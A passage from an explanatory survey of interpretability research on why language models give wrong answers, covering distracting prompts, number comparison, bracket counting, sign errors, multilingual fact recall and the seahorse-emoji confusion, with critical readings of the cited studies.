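In the smallest model, the denial had much the same effect as the statement, as the associative-memory model predicts. It had far less effect in the largest model, which may have gotten the capital wrong even without the denial in some of the remaining 9% of cases. Hijacking by a single denial therefore seems to affect mainly small models. But with 128 tokens of unrelated prose between the denial and the question, the 12B model preferred the wrong capital in 26% of cases.

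Larger models are better at resisting only some kinds of distraction. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), text added to the prompt raised the scores that Pythia models gave to the words in that text. As the models grew from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this effect weakened for false and related statements but strengthened for unrelated statements and random words.

Instructions to avoid a word also leave it partly active. Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that a concept became more accessible right after an instruction not to mention it, and they traced the effect to a few attention heads in the middle layers. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that a forbidden concept was much easier to read from the activations than an absent one, but harder to read than one that the prompt simply mentioned.

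### How the prompt shifts the balance

Part of the effect is a general tendency to favour words that have already appeared. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that models assign a higher logit to any word that appears in the prompt, even a random one. The increase is larger for words from false statements than for words from true ones. They linked the tendency to 3–10% of attention heads, and switching these heads off brought the output close to what the model produces without the distracting text.

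*From Architecture to Output* (2026) also points to attention. It planted false facts in texts of 31 lines and compared transformers with state-space models, which keep a running summary of the text instead of accessing earlier words directly. On average, the transformers repeated the falsehood on 91.1% of items and the state-space models on 52.9%.

A prompt can also weaken the correct candidate. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how a preceding sentence changed the logit of "Berlin" as the completion of "The capital of Germany is".

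| Preceding sentence | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

The false statement about Munich therefore lowers Berlin's score in addition to whatever it adds to Munich's. Kukreja and colleagues traced the loss in detail only for irrelevant sentences like the one about computers. Certain heads shifted some attention from the question to the added sentence, so the question added less to the correct answer's score. That reduction, not direct suppression by the added words, caused most of the loss. Similarly, in the Canberra calculation, Sydney outscores Canberra when the signal from "capital" is weaker.

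When irrelevant text was added to the prompt, stopping about ten heads from attending to it recovered, on average across four tasks, 57% of the lost accuracy. If false statements also draw attention away from the question, removing the false name would undo only part of the damage. That may be one reason some of Minerva's answers stayed wrong.

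## Arithmetic and brackets: correct computation outweighed by other signals

To do a sum or close a bracket in code, a model has to compute the answer from the prompt, since there is usually no stored fact to retrieve. The errors can still resemble "Sydney" for "Canberra", because the parts of the model that compute the correct answer may add less to the scores than other parts do. Those other parts can reflect an ordinary association or a habit, or they can be too imprecise to separate two similar answers.

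### 9.11 and 9.8

In 2024, several language models said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.8 when asked to compare them. That October, the research lab Transluce proposed an explanation when it released Monitor, an interface for inspecting the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Monitor shows the neurons most active on a prompt, groups them by theme and lets the user switch a group off. Some of the neurons active on the two numbers were associated with dates and Bible verses. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model compared numbers correctly more often.

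The explanation is plausible because 9.11 comes after 9.8 in both settings, since 11 September follows 8 September and verse 11 of a chapter follows verse 8. If the explanation is right, this is an associative error, because the model associates the digits with contexts in which the wrong answer would be correct.

A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, the founders' letter announcing the lab, described a similar case. Llama answered "zero" when asked how many rs are in "berry". Monitor showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When those neurons were suppressed, the model correctly answered two. This is one prompt without a control, and many other disturbances might also have changed an answer as odd as "zero".

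*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025), the closest follow-up, studied the same question in the same model but did not retest the neurons for dates and verses. The model was wrong every time when the question stood between "Q:" and "A:", and right every time in a plainer format, so the error doesn't come from an inability to compare the two numbers. Copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from the plain run into the failing one corrected the answer, and the reverse copy produced the error. An explanation based on dates and verses would have to account for this effect of format, perhaps by showing that the neurons are more active in one format than in the other.

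Sandoval also tried steering eight neurons picked for the difference in their activity between the two formats, but this corrected no errors. Most of these neurons turned out to have nearly the same activation in both formats, so the failure is weak evidence about the neurons that Transluce found.

There are reasons to be cautious about this study. It ran each format 1,000 times but always took the model's most likely word, so the repetitions amount to little more than one observation per format. In a comparison of several models, it reports error rates of 95% from ten runs, which is arithmetically impossible. It also claims that only even-numbered attention heads can repair the error, although the numbering of heads is arbitrary in the transformer design. Its logit-lens reading is supposed to show the model settling on 9.8, but it tracks the token "9", which both answers start with.

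### Other explanations for comparison errors

A model could also judge 9.11 larger than 9.8 without associating either number with dates, because 11 is larger than 8 or because 9.11 has more digits. Both rules work for whole numbers. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) found that models represent a number digit by digit, with each digit as a position on a circle, instead of by its value. Such a model can get the comparison wrong if it doesn't line up the digits by their place after the decimal point.

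In Sandoval's test, Llama compared 8.7 and 8.12 correctly in both formats, which is slight evidence against the digit rules because they would favour 8.12. Of the five pairs tested, only 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11 produced the error, and the repair worked only on the first. A better test would use numbers like 193.8 and 193.11, which match no date or Bible chapter. The digit rules predict as many errors on these as on 9.8 and 9.11, while the associations with dates and verses predict fewer.

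Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, developed an account of this kind for lengths and weights, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. If r stands for the number and s for the size of its unit, the sign of the following margin determines which quantity is larger:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

In base-10 logarithms, the numbers 110 and 1.2 together contribute about +1.96 and the units contribute −2, for a total of −0.04. The second quantity is therefore larger, but only slightly, because the two parts nearly cancel. Models made most of their errors on such close comparisons.

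The researchers tested which features best predicted how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model, preferred one metric length to the other. The true margin between the lengths explained 69% of the variation over all comparisons, but only 2% on close ones. Two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 82% over all comparisons and 76% on close ones. So on hard cases the model seems to combine these rough cues without converting both lengths to the same unit. In a causal test, changing the parts of the activations aligned with these cues shifted the output more than changing the parts aligned with competing explanations.

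Each cue is sensible and refers to something the question asks about. When the cues conflict, the model gives a wrong answer that isn't strongly associated with anything, so "associative error" would be a misleading name for this kind of mistake.

### The comparison that a probe can read

Models may also complete a comparison internally and still give the wrong answer. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Linear probes trained on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number more than 93% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 55% of the questions correctly, while the probe was correct on 95%.

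The gap is large, but it doesn't show that something overrode a comparison the model was using. The probes used a prompt with only the question, whereas the models answered after seeing one worked example. With that example, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B almost always named the second number, whatever its size. A bias toward the second position explains their answers better than competition between two values.

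The researchers also found the comparison became readable only after several layers, and they suspect it often arrives too late to be useful, like the late intermediates in two-step questions. Accuracy across models was more closely related to what probes could read in the first three layers. Ordinary fine-tuning on the task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%. Training that also rewarded a clear internal comparison raised it to 95%, though Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did slightly worse with it. Better internal comparisons seem to help, but the experiment changed the models' weights and cannot show what went wrong in any particular answer.

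### Scoring the parts that close a bracket

The clearest measurements of correct and incorrect contributions come from a simpler task, closing brackets in code. In `print(str(str(454`, three brackets are open, so the next token should be `)))`. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran et al., 2025) tested seven models on prompts of this form that required one to four closing brackets. Each of these bracket sequences is a single token in all seven models, so the task is a choice among four similar tokens.

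The researchers used direct logit attribution to measure how much each attention head or neuron adds to each token's logit at the last position. A component counts as correct on a prompt if it adds at least as much to the correct bracket token as to any of the other three. Its accuracy is the share of prompts on which it is correct.

A component can score highly on one version of the task without counting brackets. A head that favours `))))` on every prompt would score 100% when four brackets are needed and 0% otherwise. Rai and colleagues therefore treated a component as reliable, or as part of a "sound mechanism", only if it reached 70% accuracy on at least two of the four versions. They attributed the others to "faulty mechanisms", although these components may still help on some prompts.

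| Model | Accuracy, three brackets | Accuracy, four brackets | Reliable attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 1 of 144 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 2 of 384 |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 4 of 720 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 4 of 1,200 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 2 of 1,024 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 7 of 1,024 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 4 of 1,024 |

All the models were nearly perfect on one and two brackets. In CodeLlama, a single head in layer 30 was correct almost 100% of the time on all four versions, while the whole model averaged 96%. This head attends mainly to the first function name whose bracket is still open. On some prompts, therefore, the rest of the model outweighed this head's correct answer.

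The gap is more extreme in GPT-2 XL. It has 15 heads that favour the correct token on at least 70% of the four-bracket prompts, yet the model never gave the right answer. Some of these heads may favour `))))` regardless of the prompt, but they still supported the correct token, and other contributions outweighed their support.

### Why imprecise components dominate

Neurons are particularly prone to promoting the wrong variant because each can only rescale one fixed vector. For one neuron in layer 19 of CodeLlama, `)))` and `))))` rank near the top of the tokens that its vector promotes, and `)` ranks near the bottom. The neuron responds to one-bracket prompts with an average strength of −1.04, which reverses the vector and raises `)`. On four-bracket prompts, it responds with +1.29, which raises `))))` but necessarily raises `)))` too. Rai and colleagues call this noisy promotion.

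A component counted as promoting a token if it gave that token a score at least half as high as its highest score for any token. Few components consistently promoted the correct token when it was needed, and none promoted a token only when it was needed.

An invented example shows how a sum of such contributions can go wrong. Suppose four closing brackets are needed. One reliable head adds 2.0 to `))))` and nothing to `)))`. Five neurons each add 2.0 to `))))` and 2.5 to `)))`. The totals are 12.0 and 12.5, a logit difference of −0.5, so the model closes one bracket too few. With only three such neurons, the totals would be 8.0 and 7.5, and the model would answer correctly. Accuracy falls as the imprecise contributions accumulate, even though the reliable head's contribution stays the same.

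The wrong answer in these errors is closely related to the correct one, and this helps it because the same neurons promote both. But the relation is one of form. The prompt doesn't suggest `)))` the way "Australia" suggests "Sydney", and we would ordinarily say that the model miscounted. Calling these errors "associative" is a stretch, even though the candidates compete in the same way.

### Strengthening the reliable heads

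In the example, multiplying the reliable head's contribution by 1.5 adds 1.0 to `))))` and changes the difference from −0.5 to +0.5. Rai and colleagues did this to real models using a method called RASTEER. They ranked components first by how many versions of the task they were accurate on, then by how consistently and selectively they promoted the right token. They multiplied the outputs of the top-ranked components by a factor between 1.1 and 2.0, chosen on separate prompts.

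Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on both three and four brackets. Five heads were enough for three brackets. Strengthening up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all versions of the task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets, and the researchers found no explanation for this exception. Strengthening neurons alone did little for the smaller models, as one would expect if most neurons also promote incorrect answers.

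The researchers strengthened the same heads on every prompt, and accuracy on one and two brackets stayed nearly perfect. A uniform push towards `))))` would have corrected the four-bracket prompts but spoiled the others, so the strengthened heads must, as a group, distinguish between the cases. The result is good evidence that usable information was present but had too little weight. It is less direct evidence about the faulty mechanisms, because the experiment left those in place.

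Choosing heads by their importance to the task didn't work as well. The researchers used activation patching to find heads that mattered anywhere in the computation, including those that only pass information on to later layers. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening five such heads in addition to the ten already strengthened lowered accuracy from about 100% to 4%. A head that prepares an intermediate result may have to produce it at a particular strength, whereas a head that writes the final answer can usually be strengthened safely.

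To check for side effects, the researchers ran HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, with 20 heads strengthened. CodeLlama's score fell from 30.5% to 29.9%, a difference of one problem. Pythia solved one more problem and Llama2-7b solved nine more. With up to 60 heads strengthened, CodeLlama's and Pythia's scores fell by 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

The method also improved arithmetic on two numbers, though much less consistently. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35% and Llama3-8b's from 74% to 80%, but GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction. Strengthening a component can only help if it already favours the right answer often enough. The bracket prompts were unusually easy to repair because they all followed one template, differing only in the number of brackets and a three-digit number. The researchers acknowledge that synthetic data may have exaggerated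 the effect.

### A multiplication one step early

When a model writes out a longer calculation, it can make an error by performing a valid operation at the wrong time. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the expression (7*((5+9)+7)). The model correctly began with 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied 14 by 7 to get 98 and added 7 to get 105. It should have added 7 first to get 21, then multiplied by 7 to get 147.

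To trace the step, the researchers built an attribution graph, a map of which internal features influenced other features and the output. They first replaced every MLP layer with a transcoder, which is trained to produce nearly the same output as the layer using a small number of active features. A transcoder feature resembles a neuron but usually has a more readable meaning, such as multiplication. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the output logits. Its edges are weighted by the strength of each influence, and the researchers found them by working backwards from the logits. They then kept the part of the graph that accounted for most of the influence, for example 80%.

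In the graph for the faulty step, a last-layer feature associated with multiplication was unusually active. The researchers ran the model up to the error again and set this feature to zero. The model wrote "Add 7 to the result", computed 21, and then multiplied to get 147.

The repair shows that this feature tipped the choice towards multiplying, but it shows less about why the model multiplied too soon. Because the feature is in the last layer, it acts directly on the output scores. Setting it to zero is close to lowering the scores of words such as "Multiply", which raises the same doubt as removing "London" from the question about the capital of France. Addition was the only other operation in the expression, so making multiplication less likely favoured it. The model already had the right continuation as a runner-up, but the cause of the feature's premature activity lies earlier in the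 computation.

This case fits the definition of an associative error moderately well. The expression begins with "7*", so the question itself suggests multiplication, which is the right operation for the next step. The opening symbol may have caused the feature's activity, but the experiment doesn't test this. This is also a single case, from what the researchers call an exploratory study. They corrected a second error in the opposite way, by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

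### How well the graphs predict errors

Zhao and colleagues found the multiplication feature through a program that flags suspicious steps. They reduced each step's attribution graph to a list of measurements, such as the number, strength and influence of its active features and the density of its connections. They then trained a classifier on these lists to distinguish correct from incorrect steps. The other methods in the comparison used the model's output probabilities or its activations. The table gives each method's score on the scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

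| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Correct steps flagged when the graph classifier catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs contained more information about errors than the other methods could extract, but the last column shows that the method is far from a practical detector. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logical expressions were wrong, so 1,000 steps would include about two errors, and a classifier set to catch 95% of errors would raise about 790 false alarms. The researchers present the method as a scientific instrument, and it requires far more computation than ordinary checks.

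On arithmetic, leaving out the measurements of how nodes connect lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.91, while leaving out the activity and influence of the features lowered it to 0.88. Because the measurements overlap, these drops understate the value of each group, but they suggest that the strength of individual features mattered more than the graph's overall structure. The repair, which changed one feature, is consistent with this.

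Error patterns also differed between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 0.57 on word problems, below the best other method, while one trained on all three tasks did about as well on word problems as one trained only on them. Many wrong steps had measurements much like those of correct steps, and the researchers describe these as near misses.

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) used attribution graphs to study models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers in each dataset. The graphs of correct answers were deeper, more densely connected and spread over more nodes than those of incorrect answers. A shallow graph could mean that the model bypassed the documents and relied on a direct association, but a difference in averages cannot show that this happened in any one answer.

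### Silencing the wrong signal or strengthening the right one

When the model chooses between two tokens, subtracting 2 from the wrong token's logit changes the difference as much as adding 2 to the correct one's. The two remedies can affect other answers differently, though. Switching off a signal is safe only if other answers don't depend on it. Most removals of erroneous heads in long reasoning chains, for example, left correct predictions intact. But neurons for Bible verses are presumably useful for questions about the Bible, so switching them off could harm those answers.

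*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines solutions that are correct except for a plus or minus sign. In one of them, Qwen-2.5-72B calculated a determinant, a number obtained from a table of numbers by adding and subtracting products. It wrote one minus sign where a plus belonged, did everything else correctly, and got 323 instead of 83.

In several models, the researchers found late layers that pushed towards a minus. Two layers in Qwen did so whatever the right sign was, and another layer pushed back when the answer was a plus. The researchers suggest that models learn this habit because written mathematics marks negative results explicitly but usually leaves positive ones unmarked. Such a habit comes from frequency in training text, but it is better described as a default than an association, because the minus isn't linked to anything particular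 in the problem.

They then replayed the solutions up to the sign and subtracted the direction for "minus" from the activations. The table shows the effect of the strongest subtraction on determinants.

| Model | Minus signs changed in faulty solutions | Correct minus signs spoiled | Correct plus signs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 10% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 79% |
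| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 0% |

Random directions of the same size changed only one sign in 923 trials, so the effect is specific to the minus direction. But the intervention removes minus signs whether they are right or wrong. If Llama wrote 100 minus signs and ten were wrong, the intervention would, at these rates, correct three or four of those ten and make about 86 of the other 90 wrong. The first column also overstates the benefit, since 9 of Llama's 42 changes there reversed a correct sign.

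The trade-off was better on integration by parts. The same intervention changed 54% of the minus signs in Gemma's faulty solutions and spoiled 37% of its correct ones. For Qwen, the figures were 37% and 0%. The usefulness of silencing a signal therefore depends on both the task and the model, and an intervention that looks precise on errors also has to be tested on correct answers.

Strengthening avoids this problem if the strengthened component distinguishes the cases, as the bracket heads did. Such components must exist, and finding them requires a set of prompts with known answers. Agarwal and colleagues tried something similar by copying average activations from correct solutions into faulty ones just before the sign, but this repaired almost nothing. In the layers with a fixed habit, the activations were the same in both kinds of solution, so the copies contained no information about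 the right sign.

Neither approach worked on Phi-4. When it got the sign of a determinant wrong, the wrong sign led the correct one by a median of 17.8 logits, which makes it more than 50 million times as probable. About 15 layers contributed to this lead, and removing all their contributions reduced it by only 1.34 logits. Phi-4 may have computed the correct sign somewhere, but these measurements give no evidence that it did, and it could equally have miscalculated with high confidence.

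## Toronto for Ottawa: a right answer lost in the change of language

A model that has found the right answer may still have to put it into another language. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked LLaMA2-7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. In their account, the model identified "Ottawa" in English in its middle layers and then wrote 多伦多, the Chinese name for Toronto. Toronto is Canada's largest city, so this looks like the same error as answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". But here Toronto became the top candidate very late, after "Ottawa" had formed in English.

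The paper presents the Canadian case only as a diagram. Its layer-by-layer readings come from eleven similar questions about capitals, one in each non-English language tested, and from averages over many facts.

### One set of facts in many languages

The researchers built a dataset called KLAR, which has 2,619 facts in 17 languages and covers 20 relations, such as capital, native language and place of birth. Every question ends with "The answer is:", so the answer always forms at the last token. The researchers left out relations with several correct answers, such as which country borders another.

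They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 of the languages and BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, in seven. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's. They judged the whole answer because a wrong answer can start with the same token as the right one. When they asked BLOOM in Chinese which continent the Vinson Massif is on, it answered "South America" instead of "Antarctica", whose Chinese name starts with the same token.

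LLaMA2 answered 81.4% of the questions correctly in English and 53.9% in Chinese. The researchers measured consistency as the share of facts answered correctly in at least one language that were answered correctly in both. This overlap was 89% for English and Spanish but 62% for English and Chinese. Given the two accuracies, the English and Chinese overlap could not have been much above 66% (53.9/81.4). LLaMA2 must therefore have answered correctly in English nearly everything it got right in Chinese, but it missed many facts in Chinese that it got right in English.

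### Three stages of recall

Wang and colleagues propose that recall has three stages. The model first processes the relation, then extracts the answer, and finally converts it into the language of the question. The first two stages take place in a representation that the languages share.

Part of the evidence comes from the logit lens, which the researchers used to rank the correct answer at each layer, both in the language of the question and in English. In LLaMA2, both ranks improved sharply from about layer 12. At layer 28, the answer in the question's language kept rising while the English one fell back.

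In a second test, which doesn't rely on reading tokens, the researchers compared the vectors at the last token for the same question in two languages. Their cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell near the output. To find out what the vectors had in common, the researchers also compared different questions across languages, such as a question about the capital of Canada with one about the capital or official language of Spain. The layers at which these pairs became less similar mark the three stages.

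| Stage | Pairs that become less similar | LLaMA2-7B | BLOOM-560M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing the relation | Different relations | About layer 9 | About layer 9 |
| Extracting the answer | Same relation, different answers | Layer 12 | Layer 15 |
| Converting the language | Same fact in two languages | Layer 28 | Layer 19 |

High similarity before these points is less informative because most of the LLaMA2 prompts end in the same colon token, so their vectors start out alike whatever the question is.

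The shared representation is close to English only in some models. When the researchers identified the language of the ten highest-ranked tokens at each layer, English dominated LLaMA2's middle and upper layers, but BLOOM's contained English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) also found that, for a high share of final answers, some middle layer had held the correct answer in a language other than the target.

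### How often the conversion fails

Wang and colleagues selected facts that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. On average, the correct answer rose in the middle layers just as it did in successful cases, and the wrong answer overtook it only during the conversion. They call the conversion the main point of failure, but they don't count how many errors arise there and how many arise earlier. Their selection also favours this conclusion because it leaves out every fact the model could not recall in English.

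*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) counts such errors in a different model, Llama-3.2-3B, using 477 facts in each of six languages (English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish). The model answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. In 21.7% of the errors, the logit lens showed the correct English answer at around layer 21, but the answer in the target language never reached the top. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer didn't reach the top either. Out of 100 questions, the model therefore answered about 21 correctly, failed to convert the English answer into the target language on about 17, and failed before the conversion on about 62.

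Those 62 include facts the model may not know in any language and cases where the logit lens missed an answer that was present. Some of the early failures also depend on the language of the question. At layer 16, the English word for the relation, such as "religion", was the top token for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. The relation therefore seems to have a weaker influence in other languages. In the additive account of recall, a weak relation signal is enough for Sydney to score higher than Canberra.

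A failed conversion doesn't always produce a related wrong answer. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) studied OLMo-2 7B, a model trained mainly on English. On one Spanish question, "London" ranked high in the later layers while the Spanish form, "Londres", stayed low. Across languages, the model's most common failure was an incoherent answer, such as a random number or a mixture of languages. The next most common failure depended on the script. In Latin-script languages and Russian, the model tended to give the right answer in English. In the other languages, it more often gave a wrong answer in the right language, which is the only one of these failures that resembles "Toronto".

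Conversion also seems to matter less when a task requires more reasoning. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions about documents in several languages. The main errors were factual failures and imprecise answers. The paper attributes most of the loss in performance to reasoning over the documents and less of it to translating the final answer.

### Why Toronto might win

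Toronto is probably active alongside Ottawa because models retrieve many facts about a subject at once. One explanation for its late lead is that rarer names have weaker links to their translations. Chinese text presumably mentions Toronto more often than Ottawa, so training would have given the model more practice at turning the idea of Toronto into its Chinese name. In a simplified form,

logit of the Chinese name = activation of the city × strength of its link to the name

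Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation is 3 for Ottawa and 2 for Toronto. If both links to the English names have strength 1, Ottawa scores higher by 1. If Ottawa's link to its Chinese name has strength 0.5 and Toronto's has strength 1, Ottawa scores 1.5 and Toronto scores 2. Toronto is then about 1.6 times as probable as Ottawa, even though what the model stores about Canada hasn't changed. With these activations, Toronto scores higher whenever Ottawa's link is less than two thirds as strong as Toronto's.

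This is a conjecture. None of these studies compares common and rare names while holding other factors constant, and the examples from Wang and colleagues are mixed. Berlin for Bonn (as the capital of West Germany) and Madrid for Seville (as the capital of Andalusia) fit the idea because the wrong city is better known. The Hague for Amsterdam and Belfast for London don't fit, because the wrong city is less well known. The Belfast error occurred in Vietnamese, where London is "Luân Đôn" but Belfast keeps its English spelling, so a name that needs no conversion may have an advantage regardless of how famous it is. Other errors, such as Cambridge for Austin as the capital of Texas, hardly look associative.

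The closest evidence concerns how well models translate names. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, had 12 models translate the subjects and answers of the KLAR facts in isolation. Models recalled facts more consistently between two languages when they translated names well between them. The correlation was above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for answers. These correlations could partly reflect general skill in a language, and the study didn't test whether rare names are harder to translate. Being able to translate a name is also not enough for a model to recall the fact in both languages. Llama-3.1-8B could translate the subject or the answer in at least one direction for 99% of the facts, but it recalled only 60% correctly in both languages.

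*Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) comes closer to addressing frequency. In its experiments, an English model was trained further on Persian. A fact had to be well represented in the English data to transfer, but this did not guarantee transfer. The finding concerns how common the fact is in English, not how common the name is in Persian.

The error could also come from how the names are written. A model generates a Chinese name in pieces, often a character or less at a time. Toronto's name starts with 多, an everyday word for "many", while Ottawa's starts with 渥, a rare character. The model could be more likely to produce 多 because it is common in all kinds of text, even if it had learned both city names equally well. Comparing equally familiar cities whose names start with common and rare characters would help separate the two explanations.

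### Bypassing the last layers

To repair the conversion, Wang and colleagues replaced the model's last layers with a single linear step:

f(h) = βWh + b

Here h is the vector at a late layer, W is an average Jacobian from that layer to the last, and b is an average offset. The researchers computed W and b separately for each language, from 25 correctly answered questions per relation. The constant β compensates for W's tendency to underestimate changes. W includes the conversion into the target language because it is averaged over correct answers in that language, whereas the J-lens averages its Jacobian over general text. In the Canadian example, the shortcut produced the Chinese name for Ottawa.

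| Model and language | Original accuracy | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, average of 12 languages | 71.5% | 76.1% |
| LLaMA2, Chinese | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| LLaMA2, English | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| BLOOM, average of 7 languages | 43.2% | 51.7% |
| BLOOM, Chinese | 35.5% | 43.9% |
| BLOOM, English | 46.8% | 58.2% |

Part of the benefit must come from something other than a better change of language, because English improved too. If LLaMA2's shared representation is already close to English, English answers need little conversion, yet their accuracy still rose by almost four points. In BLOOM, English gained more than any other language. The average step may favour typical answers to these questions. In LLaMA2, the conversion begins at layer 28 but the shortcut starts at layer 30, so the shortcut doesn't replace the first part of the conversion. The researchers also chose β for each language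 to maximise accuracy and don't describe using a separate set of questions to do so, so the reported gains may be somewhat too high.

Lu and colleagues tested the conversion more directly. Llama-3.2-3B was right 56.1% of the time when given the English answer and asked to translate it. MLP layers 22 to 27 contributed most both to these translations and to ordinary recall, but the activations in the two tasks had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. The model therefore seemed to have a better way of translating that it didn't fully use when recalling facts.

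To make the model use it, the researchers averaged the activations over translation prompts, subtracted the average over recall prompts and added the difference at layer 21. When the model had found the correct English answer to a test question, it now converted that answer correctly 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. The researchers used the same vector for all languages and relations, so it could not have supplied the answer to any particular question. The improvement is therefore good evidence that many of the lost answers were recoverable. The method also works on questions whose answers nobody has supplied, unlike the repairs that train a model on the correct answers.

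A second vector, taken from prompts with five worked examples, strengthened the earlier stage of recall. The two vectors together raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points. Fine-tuning and putting five examples in the prompt each achieved higher accuracy overall.

Changing the question can also help. Liu and colleagues added the subject's English name in brackets after its name in the original language, which raised accuracy from 43% to 56% for OLMo-2 13B and from 71% to 76% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the question about Canada, this would add "Canada" but not "Ottawa", so the gain probably comes from better recall before the conversion, where Lu and colleagues found most of the failures.

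Von Rad and colleagues instead trained OLMo-2 7B with rewards for answering the same question correctly in 12 languages. Its accuracy on KLAR rose from 24.6% to 33.0% in languages used in training and from 13.3% to 19.2% in ten others. Most of the improvement came from fewer incoherent answers, so it is weak evidence about errors like "Toronto".

### Whether the English words have any effect

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether a Claude model uses such English words to produce a Chinese answer. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. It also showed the word "Chinese", which suggests that the model represented the output language separately from the meaning.

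The researchers then swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer". The model's answer changed from 大 to 长, the Chinese word for "long". The swap used only English directions, so in this example their content influenced the Chinese answer.

This is a single example, and the swap could have changed the Chinese answer directly, since the directions for "big" and 大 may overlap. The researchers could help rule this out by comparing the depths at which the English and Chinese swaps take effect, as they did for "spider" and "8".

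English words may also be easier for a lens to surface. A token's logit depends on the length of its direction as well as on how closely the activation aligns with it. Suppose an activation of length 10 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the directions for both "big" and 大. If the first direction has length 1.2 and the second has length 1, the scores are 7.2 and 6, so the English word ranks higher despite the equal similarity. The logit lens has the same weakness, so the prominence of English in LLaMA2's middle layers could be partly an effect of the measurement. The cosine similarities between languages avoid this problem because they don't involve output tokens, but they show only that the languages share a representation, not whether it is English.

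## The seahorse emoji: a right concept with no token to express it

Llama could have written the Chinese name for Ottawa instead of "Toronto", but a model can't write a seahorse emoji, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character and emoji, doesn't include one. According to duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, a proposal to add it failed in 2018. Many language models nevertheless answered that the emoji existed, and printed a fish, a horse or a unicorn instead.

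### What the models wrote

Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* dates the first reports to October 2024, but the behaviour became widely known in September 2025. In a sample answer from that month on seahorse-bench, a website that tests models on the question, Kimi K2 printed a unicorn, a horse's face and an octopus, rejecting each in turn. It then wrote that no standalone seahorse emoji existed, but went on to invent a combined emoji that supposedly included a seahorse.

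A user of the forum Lemmy posted an answer in which GPT-5 went through a unicorn, a dragon, merpeople, a shrimp, a horse and then a jellyfish, rejecting each one. The news site heise reported in *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* that Claude did little better than GPT-5, while Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly.

Some models did not correct the mistake. In another sample on seahorse-bench, the small model Qwen2.5 7B printed a dinosaur emoji and described it as part of the fish family. A commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News reported that Gemma 3 answered yes, printed a horse emoji and stopped.

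### Reading the middle layers

Theia Vogel, an independent AI researcher, proposed an explanation in the essay *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (October 2025). Vogel applied the logit lens to Llama-3.3-70B, an open 80-layer model from Meta, at the point in its answer after the claim that the emoji exists, where the emoji itself should appear. Llama writes many emoji as three tokens, so Vogel read three consecutive positions.

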